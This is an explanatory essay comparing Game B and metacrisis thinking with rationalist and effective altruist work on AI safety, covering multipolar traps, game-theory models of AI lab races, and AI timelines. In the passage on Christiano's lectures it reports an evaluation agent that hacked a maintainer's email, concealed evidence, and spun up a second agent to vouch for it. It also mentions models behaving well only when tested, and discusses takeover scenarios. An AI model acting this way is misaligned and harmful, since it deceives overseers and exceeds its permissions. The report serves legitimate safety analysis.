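# Game B and the sensemaking scene compared with rationalist and effective altruist AI safety

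## The two communities and the idea of Moloch that they share

Game B is a project to replace present-day civilisation with one that runs on cooperation. Rationalists and effective altruists, two movements with many members in common, are known for worrying about artificial intelligence (AI) and trying to make it safe. People in all these groups think humanity may well destroy itself, and they put much of the blame on competition that pushes everyone into choices that leave them all worse off. They all call this kind of competition Moloch. Game B speakers want to redesign the civilisation that produces it, while rationalists and effective altruists have mostly worked on AI itself.

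### Who belongs to each

Game B began around 2012 with Jim Rutt, a former technology executive who has chaired the Santa Fe Institute (a centre for the study of complex systems), the entrepreneur Jordan Hall and a few others. In Denizen's podcast episode *Game B with Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall*, Rutt says the aim is a new "social operating system" for a whole civilisation. They call the existing one Game A. The project sits within a wider sensemaking scene, or liminal web, whose members want people to get better at understanding the world together. They meet mainly through long recorded conversations on podcasts, YouTube and an online venue called The Stoa. *The Sense-Making Web*, a post that tried to introduce the scene to rationalists, lists some common beliefs, including that the world faces some kind of crisis, that meditation and other spiritual practices give insight needed to get through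 it, and that authority should move from the centre to decentralised groups. One reader replied that they still had no idea who the post was about. Daniel Schmachtenberger, the scene's best-known speaker on global dangers, defined an existential risk on the podcast Future Thinkers as one that could stop us from existing, as opposed to a catastrophe that some people survive.

The rationalists gathered around LessWrong, a forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog. They study logic, probability and how human judgement goes wrong, and they meet online and in local groups. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. It has its own forum and conferences. Both movements use "existential risk" more broadly than Schmachtenberger did on that podcast.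 The term covers human extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count.

Effective altruists compare problems by scale (how big the problem is), neglectedness (how few people work on it) and tractability (how much more work would help). A common way of writing the tests makes them multiply:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

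The factors on the right are scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Even an enormous problem scores zero if extra work on it achieves nothing. A small field scores higher on neglectedness because each extra dollar increases its funding by a larger percentage.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity intend. AI governance is work on the laws, treaties, company rules and institutions that shape who builds AI and under what conditions.

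### Alexander's essay

The name Moloch comes from Alexander's (2014) blog post *Meditations on Moloch*, which starts from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". In the poem, Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, stands for modern civilisation with its prisons, armies and smokestacks. Alexander reads the poem as an answer to the question of who keeps the system going if everyone hates it. In his view nobody does, because people follow their incentives, which add up to something no one chose. Giving the system a god's name is a way of noticing that no one controls it.

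He asks the reader to imagine a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing any person who breaks a rule, speaks against one, or fails to enforce one. Every citizen hates this arrangement, but it lasts because the others would kill whoever stopped first.

His other examples are less contrived. In one, rats arrive on an island full of food and spend their spare time making art. They breed until the island can feed no more rats. Then one sect gives up art to look for food and leaves more descendants than its neighbours, and after some generations no rat makes art. Greedier rats also outbreed a sect that tries to save the island's dwindling nuts. A garment maker who would like to pay higher wages cannot, because cheaper rivals would bankrupt him. Countries pay for armies they would not need if no other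 country had one.

Alexander calls these cases multipolar traps. Competitors get a chance to gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value. Those who do so prosper, and the rest must copy them or drop out. Soon everyone is in the same relative position as before but has lost what they sacrificed. Where competition is weaker, as among scientific journals or members of Congress, the result is wasteful but not ruinous.

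Alexander gives four reasons why competition has not yet destroyed everything people value, as it did the rats' art. There are spare resources, for now. Physical limits restrain exploitation, since a starved labourer produces little. Firms and politicians win partly by giving customers and voters what they want. People also coordinate, through governments, professional codes and the shunning of cheats. He expects technology to erode these restraints. Machines don't need sleep, and minds that can copy themselves would use up any surplus. A firm staffed by robots would not need to please workers, and even coordination would fail against something stronger than everybody combined.

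A society could try to isolate itself, ban dangerous research and restrain its markets, but outsiders would still compete with it. It would have to join the race, lose, or spend ever more on keeping them out. Alexander therefore ends by proposing a "Gardener" over the entire universe. He takes from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the idea that an AI able to design better AIs could soon become so much more capable than everyone else that it could permanently end all competition. "Only another god can kill Moloch," he writes. On this view, alignment is crucial because human values would be safe under an AI that shared them, but nothing people care about would survive under one with other goals.

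### A race between two labs

Suppose two AI labs each choose between care and haste. The first number in each cell is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's.

| | B careful | B hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A hasty** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 from haste and 3 from care. If B is hasty, A gets 1 from haste and 0 from care. A therefore does better with haste whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because both choose haste and get 1 each when they would get 3 each if both were careful.

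Alexander's country of electric shocks differs from a race between AI labs. If its citizens all stopped at the same time, none would have a reason to start again, so they only need a way to stop together. Two labs that agreed to slow down would each still gain by speeding up, so they need something that changes the payoffs or who decides.

| | Both careful | A hasty, B careful | A careful, B hasty | Both hasty |
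|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No remedy** | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |
| **Penalty of 2 for haste** | 3, 3 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | −1, −1 |
| **Each lab counts the other's payoff as its own** | 6, 6 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| **One controller, who adds up both payoffs** | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A treaty or a law can impose the penalty. With a penalty of 2, a lab gets 3 for care and 2 for haste if its rival is careful, and 0 for care and −1 for haste if its rival is hasty. Without the penalty, haste gains a lab only 1, so any penalty above 1 would be enough if every violation were caught, and a penalty of 2 is enough as long as the labs expect inspectors to catch more than half. But the penalty has to bind both labs, and this is where Alexander's walled society runs into trouble. If the penalty binds only A, then A is careful, B is hasty, and A gets 0, which is less than it gets in the unregulated race.

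Changing the labs' values can have the same effect without enforcement. If a lab values its rival's payoff as much as its own, care is worth 6 to it and haste 4 when the rival is careful, and care is worth 4 and haste 2 when the rival is hasty. Any weight above one third on the rival's payoff is enough to make the lab prefer care. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blogger's reply to the essay, suggests that people might escape the trap if they were 95% selfish instead of 100%. A weight of one twentieth would be too small to change what these two labs do, but it could have much more effect where one actor's haste hurts hundreds of others.

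The controller picks the cell with the highest total, where both labs choose care. This is a small version of Alexander's ending, and the outcome depends on what the controller wants. A controller who valued only Lab A's payoff would pick the cell where A gets 4 and B gets nothing. Alexander's human example is an absolute monarch, who has supposedly won every competition already, and he admits that the monarch may be Stalin. Some readers objected that real autocrats never stop competing, because they have to keep their generals and officials loyal.

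The numbers are open to dispute. *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on a possible race between states to build superintelligence, argues that the assumptions that make such a race attractive also make it extremely dangerous. If so, 4 is too high a reward for haste. If the reward were 2, a lab that trusts its rival to be careful would do best by being careful too (3 against 2), while a lab that expects its rival to be hasty would still choose haste (1 against 0). The labs would then be in much the same position as the citizens with the electric shocks, and credible assurances could be enough.

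### What Game B borrowed

Game B speakers use both of Alexander's terms freely. Schmachtenberger's website, Civilization Emerging, carries *Misalignment, AI & Moloch*, a video conversation with Liv Boeree, who has done much to popularise the name Moloch. Its chapters include "Capitalism & Moloch" and "Moloch Driving AI Development". In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, Schmachtenberger defines a multipolar trap as a general form of the arms race and the tragedy of the commons (the ruin of a shared resource by users who each take too much). Someone does something that benefits them greatly in the short run but harms the whole in the long run, and the others must follow or lose. In the show's *Transcript of EP 231*, Rutt applies the term to war, to the AI race between the United States and China, and to commercial artists who must adopt image generators or lose their customers.

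Alexander very probably coined the term "multipolar trap". Second Renaissance's *Multipolar trap*, an entry in a lexicon from the sensemaking scene, traces it to his essay "as far as we can tell", and raises the question of why Schmachtenberger does not just say "collective action problem". The adjective probably came from Bostrom, whom Alexander quotes at length. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* cites *Superintelligence* for the idea of a multipolar scenario, in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. The word therefore fits the ending of Alexander's essay, where the way out of having many poles is to have one. Game B speakers kept the word but want a decentralised civilisation.

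The examples that Schmachtenberger and Alexander share are weaker evidence, because most of them were stock examples long before 2014. Both discuss polluted water, arms races and races to the bottom. In The Great Simplification's *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023), Schmachtenberger imagines a people who refuse to whip an ox in front of a plough and lose out to neighbours who are willing. Alexander makes a similar point when he says that farmers displaced foragers whether or not farming made anyone happier.

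Game B could have got its analysis from sources other than Alexander's essay. Rutt dates the 64-page paper behind the project and the group's first meeting to 2012, while Rebel Wisdom, a media outlet that interviewed the original members, says 2013. Both dates precede the essay, but they do not quite show that the founders were complaining about rivalry from the start. On Denizen, Rutt recalls his early worries as a widening wealth gap, declining social capital and a poor quality of life for most people. The contrast between a "win-win" and a "win-lose" civilisation appears in a later wiki, which Hall says he and Rutt had no part in writing. Still, Rutt knew earlier work on the mechanism and did not need Alexander to explain it. When Schmachtenberger explained multipolar traps to him, Rutt called them a slight generalisation of existing game theory and recommended *The Logic of Collective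 Action*, a 1965 book by the economist Mancur Olson.

Schmachtenberger's own formula is that rivalrous games multiplied by exponential technology "self terminate". It appears in Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, a short statement that the website Emerge dates to June 2018. He credits his colleague Forrest Landry with part of the reasoning, on how technology upsets balances of power that evolution maintains. Alexander had also argued that technology makes every trap worse. So Game B took the name, and almost certainly the term, from Alexander, but both communities drew most of the analysis from game theory and economics.

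### If Moloch always wins, why is anything left?

Some of the sharpest doubts about the essay come from rationalists. In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), Zvi Mowshowitz goes through Alexander's examples one at a time and finds that most do not end as the theory predicts. Poison does not keep getting into the coffee. Most employers pay more than the minimum wage. Countries spend a tolerable share of their economies on their militaries, and the United States has been annoyed for years that its allies spend too little. Nearly all cells are not cancerous. Scientists are working together to expose bad statistics. He more or less concedes the example of Congress. He thinks the overall record is too consistent to be luck, so something must be holding competition back.

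Mowshowitz traces Alexander's gloom to a hidden assumption of perfect competition, in which many sellers offer an identical product, entry is free and everyone has full information. The price then falls to the cost of making one more unit, leaving sellers nothing to spare. These conditions seldom hold in real life. Alexander can answer that he listed four restraints himself and only denied that they would last. But Mowshowitz thinks the list is incomplete. He points out that people had plenty worth having even before they escaped the Malthusian trap, the state in which population grows until most live near subsistence, and spare resources cannot explain that.

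He also suggests, though he admits he has not yet made the case, that people often sacrifice what they value to be seen doing it, and that these sacrifices are seldom efficient. If he is right, culture matters more than the payoff table shows, a view closer to Game B's than to Alexander's.

Competition is restrained partly because people meet again. Suppose the two labs play the original game repeatedly, and each stays careful until the other is hasty, then is hasty from then on. Let *p* be the chance of another round. If both stay careful, each has an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*). A lab that is hasty first gets 4 once and then 1 a round, for an expected total of 4 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Staying careful is better whenever *p* is above one third, even without a treaty, altruism or a ruler.

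The argument fails if one player can end the game by moving fast. A lab whose AI wins outright need not fear retaliation, so *p* drops to zero. Mowshowitz concedes that his reasons for optimism do not hold against artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly every mental task) or any other optimising process of that strength. This favours working on AI directly. If ordinary competition usually leaves room for good things and AI is the exception, rebuilding civilisation is an indirect way to deal with AI. Schmachtenberger would deny that AI is the only exception. In his conversation with Rutt, he names drones and gene drives (engineered genes that spread through a wild population) as technologies that could soon give small groups the power to cause a catastrophe. If he is right, AI is only one of several contests in which the loser may not get another round.

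## The case for redesigning civilisation, and the objections to it

### From a political party to a new civilisation

Game B began as a way to recruit people to a political party. As Rutt tells it on Denizen, in about 1994, when he was chief technology officer of a multinational publishing company, he started to think that society was heading in the wrong direction. He left business in 2000 and went to the Santa Fe Institute, where he met Hall, a new trustee. In about 2008 the two talked for three or four hours and found they largely agreed. Rutt's 64-page paper of 2012, which he calls a brain dump, grew out of his own thinking and their later conversations. He sent it first to Hall.

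In September 2012 eight or nine people flew to Staunton, Virginia, to decide what to do about it. They decided to start a political party, though they knew nothing about political parties. They met again about every six weeks, worked online in between, and launched the Emancipation Party late that year with 25 or 30 core members. Its proposals, which Rutt still gives an A+, included a "citizenship wage" (a basic income for everyone), a new monetary system, radical transparency and an end to the war on drugs.

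Hall had drawn Game B on the office whiteboard as a ramp leading up to the political party. Over the following months, most of the group lost interest in the party but not in Game B. Rutt says they had naively supposed that adding ten reforms to the existing state and economy would be enough. They came to think that society's institutions adapt far more slowly than its technology changes, and that no party could fix this by passing laws, so they aimed instead for a new "social operating system".

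The group then fell apart as its factions disagreed over several projects, including an online platform built from Reddit's source code. Rutt estimates that the community had at most a hundred people. They had never discussed governance because they assumed it would emerge. When Rutt saw that the factions would not make peace, he declared "spore mode", meaning that everyone would take the ideas out into the world, where they might grow again in better conditions. He gives no year, but the group had met for about nine months, which would put the end around the middle of 2013.

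Rutt sees the irony that a movement for a cooperative civilisation could not get a hundred people to cooperate. Jenny Stefanotti, the host of Denizen, suggests a kinder interpretation to him: scattering was the right way to govern something so complex, and the mistake was expecting everyone to agree. One failed group proves little about what is possible. But Rutt says every member was good-hearted, so good intentions were not enough even at that size, and Game B needs methods that work for billions of people.

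Hall, Schmachtenberger and Forrest Landry developed the ideas further. In *Jordan Hall on AI, the Commons, and the Church*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show recorded in early 2025, Rutt describes the ideas as they then stood. People would form groups of up to about 150, a common estimate of how many relationships one person can keep up. Each group would agree on a short list of principles, such as increasing human well-being while leaving enough of nature for ecosystems to flourish. Groups would try different principles, compare results and change course. Rutt concedes that going beyond 150 people is much harder.

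Hall had by then turned to Christianity. He argues that a group holds together only when shared practices bind its members to something they place above themselves, as the worship of Athena did for the Athenians. He thinks groups that claim to worship nothing usually worship money, reason or a guru without admitting it, and that this is why so many of them collapse. He considers Rutt's list of principles a small religion already. Rutt, who doesn't believe in metaphysical foundations, calls it a hypothesis that experience could overturn. Hall's theory might explain the quarrels of 2013, but so might the simpler fact that nobody had agreed on how to settle disputes.

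### Schmachtenberger's argument

Schmachtenberger, who co-founded the Civilization Research Institute and the Consilience Project with Zak Stein, a philosopher of education, makes the fullest case for redesigning civilisation. He uses "metacrisis" for his claim that the major global risks share causes and that nobody can solve them one by one. "Polycrisis", by contrast, usually means only that several crises affect each other. *Metacrisis*, an overview of the term's history, finds an earlier form of the idea in the phrase "meta-system of problems", from a 1970 document of the Club of Rome, the group behind *The Limits to Growth*. It traces the present use of "meta-crisis" to a 2011 paper on innovation by the economists David Lane and Dimitri van der Leeuw.

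Schmachtenberger starts from the growing power of technology, which makes people better able to destroy as well as to create. He often treats August 1945 as a turning point, when the United States dropped nuclear bombs on Japan and showed that humanity could do itself enormous harm in a short time.

Multipolar traps then lead people to use this power badly. No one wants climate change, but each country has reason to let others pay for preventing it. Schmachtenberger calls such mechanisms "generator functions" because they keep generating dangers. If a treaty removed one danger, the mechanism would soon produce another.

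He also applies the vocabulary of AI safety to the economy. AI researchers worry about a machine that pursues a narrow goal so well that it destroys everything else. On this view a market economy already behaves like such a machine, because it steers effort towards profit and whatever has no price loses out. Nate Hagens, who hosts The Great Simplification and has recorded a long series with Schmachtenberger, describes the world economy as a superorganism that converts as much energy as possible into goods and status. If civilisation is misaligned, then an AI that faithfully does what its makers want will make the misalignment worse. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because an economy runs on people, who can vote for a carbon tax or refuse to do a job, and a runaway machine would not be restrained in this way.

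Schmachtenberger sees two likely futures, which he calls attractors, a term from the study of complex systems for states that a system tends to settle into. P2P Foundation's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis*, which carries a summary by the writer Benjamin Life, identifies them as catastrophe and dystopia. In a catastrophe, one part of the system, such as the climate or the financial system, fails and the failure spreads. In a dystopia, a central power prevents this by watching and controlling everyone.

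Measures to prevent catastrophe make tyranny more likely, and vice versa. Suppose that anyone with a modest laboratory could make a deadly virus. A government could stop them only by watching every laboratory, and a government able to do that could also crush any opposition. If citizens took those powers away, the government could no longer stop people from making the virus.

Schmachtenberger's third attractor is a civilisation that escapes both. It would spread ability and wisdom widely instead of concentrating them, and would grow stronger under stress. It would also have to coordinate across the whole planet, or catastrophe would still be possible. These are requirements more than a design, and the rest of the argument could be sound even if nothing met them. Alexander's Gardener amounts to giving up on a third attractor and hoping for a benevolent version of the second.

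### What Game B would do about AI

Rutt's main conclusion about AI is that it speeds up Game A. If the present civilisation is heading for collapse, cheap and capable AI will make it collapse sooner, even if nobody builds a superintelligence. Schmachtenberger's conversation with Boeree on Civilization Emerging covers the same concern, with one chapter on how AI accelerates existing problems and another on the risks before artificial general intelligence.

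Hall says that when he worked with Schmachtenberger and Landry, they separated catastrophic dangers from existential ones and counted AI among the very few in the existential group. AI, unlike Teflon, can help people invent a better version of it. A programmer whom AI makes three times as productive can help build the next AI, which might make programmers ten times as productive. Much as a rationalist might, Hall expects this loop to concentrate power among those closest to it. This could lead to rule by a few people, one person or an AI, but he thinks none of these would be stable and that everything people value would eventually be lost.

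Hall proposes a different remedy, which is to have the commons govern AI. By the commons he means communities with shared practices, including churches. He thinks people wrongly assume that the job must fall to either the state or the market. Companies chase money, and governments race each other, as when Americans justify spending $500 billion on AI by saying that China will otherwise win. He also denies that anyone can align an AI with humanity, because humanity has no single soul to align it with, whereas a person has one or can recover one.

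Hall proposes a personal AI for everyone, running on hardware its owner controls and trained on details of the owner's life. It would filter out scams and manipulation and help its owner work out what they value. He expects people to prefer it to a general model because it would know them better, and he thought a first product could be ready within a year. Rutt would connect these assistants in a network of people who trust one another. He asks Hall whether all this could happen before an oligarchy or a single superintelligence emerges. Hall replies that it could, but that whether it will is a spiritual question.

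Schmachtenberger's own argument suggests a problem with this plan. A powerful AI in every home would make dictatorship less likely, but it would also give more people dangerous abilities. Although a personal assistant might protect its owner from fraud, it could do much less about a virus made by a stranger.

Other proposals are closer to ordinary politics. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who has spent over a decade on these questions recommends digital democracy on Taiwan's model, along with tools that help large numbers of people trust each other. In Taiwan's best-known experiment, members of the public posted short statements about how to regulate Uber and voted on each other's. Software grouped the voters by opinion and picked out statements that appealed to opposing groups. Other countries can copy and test this reform. But the Emancipation Party's founders decided that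 reforms of this kind were not enough, and digital democracy would not by itself stop one country from racing another.

### Causes and symptoms

McLean, a former particle physicist who worked on AI safety, now runs the integral altruism network, which tries to connect effective altruists with the sensemaking scene. He has made the case for the metacrisis in effective altruists' terms, in a dialogue on their Forum. In it, Diego is developing an alignment technique, and his manager, Amina, tries to cheer him up by explaining how it might save the world. She says Anthropic might use it if it works. Diego asks about all the other companies, and about models that anyone can download. Amina hopes for legislation, but Diego says that is going badly. He argues that even if every AI were safe, someone would eventually engineer a pandemic, and then another danger would follow, and that "if you roll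 the dice over and over again, eventually you're going to lose".

That is true if the risk stays constant. With a 1% chance of extinction each year, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving a century and less than a 1% chance of surviving five. Halving the yearly risk would raise these figures only to 61% and 8%. But if the risk started at 1% and shrank by 2% of its value each year, the chance of surviving for ever would be about 61%. Dealing with dangers one at a time can therefore work if each success reduces the risk faster than new technology increases it. Diego's argument depends on the further claim that this will not happen in the present civilisation.

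He supports it by tracing the causes back. An AI company might release an unsafe system because it is in a race, and it is in a race because of Moloch. Amina thinks the chain stops there, with game theory and human nature. Diego says Moloch survives partly because people believe that rivalry is natural. He adds that Moloch does not explain why everyone wants powerful AI so much, and he also blames the beliefs that better technology is always good and that markets can be trusted. These beliefs belong to modernity, the culture the Enlightenment produced. He grants that modernity doubled life expectancy and halved child mortality, but he thinks it is too immature for the power it now has.

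Schmachtenberger's view is somewhat different. *Metacrisis* divides writers on the subject into those who look for root causes in culture and psychology and those who look in economic structures, and places him mainly in the second group. He argues that a new culture will achieve little unless it also solves the coordination problem, since a wise AI company would still lose to a reckless one. By his argument, a change of heart in a few companies would not be enough, and Diego needs a change that reaches nearly all the competitors or alters the rules they compete under.

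Amina and Diego then score the metacrisis on the three tests that effective altruists use, giving it 10 out of 10 for scale, 9 for neglectedness and 2 for tractability. Diego guesses that at least ten times as many people work on alignment. This allows a rough check of whether low tractability defeats the case for working on the metacrisis. If he is right and the two problems are equally large, one more person would increase the effort on the metacrisis by at least ten times the percentage that they would add to alignment. Working on the metacrisis would then do more good if a 1% increase in effort solved more than a tenth as large a share of it as the same increase would solve of alignment. That threshold is low, but nobody knows whether the metacrisis is tractable enough to meet it.

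Amina's strongest objection is that there isn't time. She cites *AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025, and says that a patient having a heart attack needs a defibrillator, not a low-fat diet. Diego replies that AI may take much longer than people in San Francisco expect, so some people should prepare for that. He also says that culture can change quickly, and his example is that Amina has never heard of the internet craze Skibidi Toilet. Finally, he argues that AI itself could speed up the cultural change needed.

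His first answer is reasonable, but it raises the bar for work on culture. If that work helps only when powerful AI arrives late, and the chance of that is one in five, the bar rises from a tenth to a half. A commenter pointed out that Diego changes the meaning of "culture" in his second answer. Children pick up new jokes in weeks, but that doesn't show how fast a society can give up its deepest assumptions. The third answer may be right, but the companies that control the best AI are the ones caught in the race, and they might use it to promote a quite different culture.

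By the end, Diego makes the more modest suggestion that the metacrisis may be more useful as a way of looking at problems than as a cause to work on, and that effective altruists should support some people who take the wide view alongside those who take the narrow one. Amina accepts this and keeps her job. Wilberg (2025), in *Metacrisis and AI governance*, similarly asks what AI governance researchers could learn from metacrisis theory, including about the nature of the threats and the choice of research priorities.

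### Is the culture really too immature?

One reader said the dialogue had only strengthened his commitment to effective altruism. He accepted that technology and global connections had made self-destruction easier. But he thought Diego had simply asserted that culture was too immature to cope, and had put values, symbols and everything else under one heading when some surely matter more than others. He said countries have often coordinated when it mattered, for example to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, ban chemical weapons and phase out CFCs, which were destroying the ozone layer. Perhaps, he suggested, humanity already has the right tools and should strengthen them.

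He also thought Diego's argument from history was inconsistent. Diego cites the falls of the Babylonians, Romans, Mongols and Ottomans as evidence that the present civilisation will fall too. If they fell regardless of their culture, a new culture won't help. If their cultures were to blame, their falls are weak evidence about a civilisation with a different one. Another commenter added that Diego's examples were mostly states and dynasties, which rivals or rebels replaced, and that not all of their regions went into long decline.

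McLean's reply focused on the assumptions behind the criticism. The reader doubted that modernity had harmed mental health, because mental health is hard to compare across time. McLean agreed that no study had settled the question, but said the harm felt real from his own life and the lives of people around him, and that treating published research as the only way to know things is too narrow. The reader had also said that a few ruthless people can force everyone else to compete. McLean asked how confident anyone should be that game theory describes human beings so well. He thought economic growth might stop improving lives once societies pursue it hard enough, because a measure tends to become less accurate when people optimise it.

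He did not take up the treaties, which are the most important part of the objection. A defender of the metacrisis could say the treaties dealt with easier cases. Chemical companies had substitutes for CFCs to sell, and bomb-makers need uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can track. A lab that gives up its lead in AI has no comparable substitute. Even so, the culture that negotiated those treaties is the one Diego calls immature. The treaties make it hard to maintain that rivalry always wins, though they don't show that this culture can control AI.

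The reader also asked how anyone could score tractability when the movement is still working out what the problem is. Diego had compared the metacrisis to the suffering of wild animals, another cause that sounds hopeless. But the reader said that people know what the problem is with wild animal suffering and have some promising solutions, such as eradicating the screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living flesh. McLean has since passed on, without fully endorsing it, a reply from the metacrisis side that effective altruists are looking for their keys under the lamppost, where problems are easy to state and model, and that someone should be building new lampposts.

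### Who would carry out the reform?

In an earlier Forum thread, from January 2023, someone asked why effective altruists had so little to say about the metacrisis. In one of the longest answers, a commenter agreed that effective altruists underrated coordination problems, and said this would probably be their own top priority if they expected AI to take longer. But they saw a catch-22, because reforming anything takes companies, government departments and other institutions that work well, and the problem is that most of them don't. They recommended finding the "pockets of sanity" that still function, helping them to grow, and starting new ones.

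Rutt could accept nearly all of this. His groups of 150 are meant to start new pockets of sanity instead of repairing old institutions. But he lacks a successful example on a larger scale. Another contributor to the thread, who had written about Game B, had similar doubts. He was 75% confident that civilisations like the present one do not inherently destroy themselves, 90% confident that Game B was unnecessarily vague, and 85% confident that it lacked tangible feedback, so that its members would struggle to tell whether they were making progress.

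Some people in the scene share the pessimism. Jonathan Rowson, the chess grandmaster who co-founded the think tank Perspectiva, has endorsed the writer Meg Wheatley's view that people cannot change whole systems in the way they keep saying they must. A commenter on *what is integral altruism*, a post about McLean's network, says the metacrisis community has real analytical tools but that they have led to few actions.

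McLean largely agrees. He describes the movement as mostly in "diagnosis mode" and says it has no wins yet by effective altruists' standards. The projects he cites are small, such as Perspectiva's "antidebates", which are meant to help groups think better together. Boeree has adapted them for a discussion of AI safety. McLean defends these projects as parts of an ecosystem, arguing that no single AI safety project could save the world alone either. But he admits that most writing on the metacrisis ignores the possibility that powerful AI will arrive soon, and that its proposals tend to assume there is plenty of time.

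## The case for working on AI directly, and the objections to it

### From extinction to alignment research

Rationalists and effective altruists start from the possibility that powerful AI could arrive soon and kill everyone. Most writing on the metacrisis ignores this possibility. They also argue that researchers can state the problem precisely enough to run experiments on it, and that people should work where their extra effort makes the most difference.

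Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, makes the first point bluntly. He earlier helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him defining an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would have as little effect as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. Even if they lived, he says, a takeover would end human self-determination, so effective altruists would still count it as an existential catastrophe.

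The problem is that training rewards a model for scoring well, which is not the same as doing what people want. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts an example from Christiano's lectures. In a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. It hid the evidence from the project's maintainer, hacked the maintainer's email, and created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request. Researchers can change how they train a model, repeat a test like this, and see whether the behaviour stops. A good result would be weaker evidence than a bad one, because a model might behave well only when it detects a test.

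The tests of scale, neglectedness and tractability all point to alignment research. Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and that a research programme lowers it to 9.99%. With about eight billion people alive, the programme would save 800,000 lives on average, without counting future generations. The work is neglected, since far fewer people work on making AI safe than on making it more capable, and it is tractable, since researchers have experiments to run. The weak point of the argument is that nobody can measure whether a programme lowers the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point.

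AI policy matters because a technique helps only if researchers finish it in time and companies use it. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will help find the answer while they are improving each other. If he is right, laws and agreements that give researchers more time may do as much good as another alignment technique.

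### How much time is there?

The best evidence on timing comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying performance data, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration.

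Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that the speed-up of Anthropic's researchers must be much larger than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, separates progress into computing power and better software. If each used to supply half and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total (½ + 3 × ½ = 2). Finding better software takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the work, so tripling it takes nine times as much work. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, and the company's staff informally estimate about twelve times. She says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence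 within a year.

Her sums depend heavily on the starting figure. Lorica notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. At 1.4, the same half-and-half assumptions require researchers to be only about three times as productive. Outsiders can't check which figure is better, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks time is running out, but he too allows that the estimates may be wrong or that bottlenecks may appear. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

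Research can move fast even when today's models are not about to take over. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Christiano told his audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", roughly a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his estimate for the coming year. He told Patel that, without a slowdown, there is a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. If the 10% and one-in-three figures cover the same twelve months, he expects people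 to keep control of such a system about 70% of the time, at least at first. These are the judgements of one well-informed person, and nobody has a track record of forecasting AI takeovers.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but to change society more slowly. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but patients will still wait for clinical trials unless regulators find a faster way to run them. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced.

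These bottlenecks are a better reason to expect a slow economic transformation than a slow takeover. An AI that could break into computer systems would not have to wait for hospitals to adopt it. AI could also speed up researchers without being able to write a good paper alone. But Kapoor and colleagues also say that alignment is only one defence among many and that society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents is the most neglected, and that advice holds whether AI arrives early or late.

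The evidence on time weakens the case for cultural change but doesn't rule it out. A 50% chance that only three years remain would, taken alone, halve the value of work that needs longer. Under the earlier assumptions, that would raise the bar for work on the metacrisis from a tenth to a fifth. A larger obstacle is that AI could be transforming the economy and politics by the time a new culture was ready, even if people still controlled it.

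### The social turn

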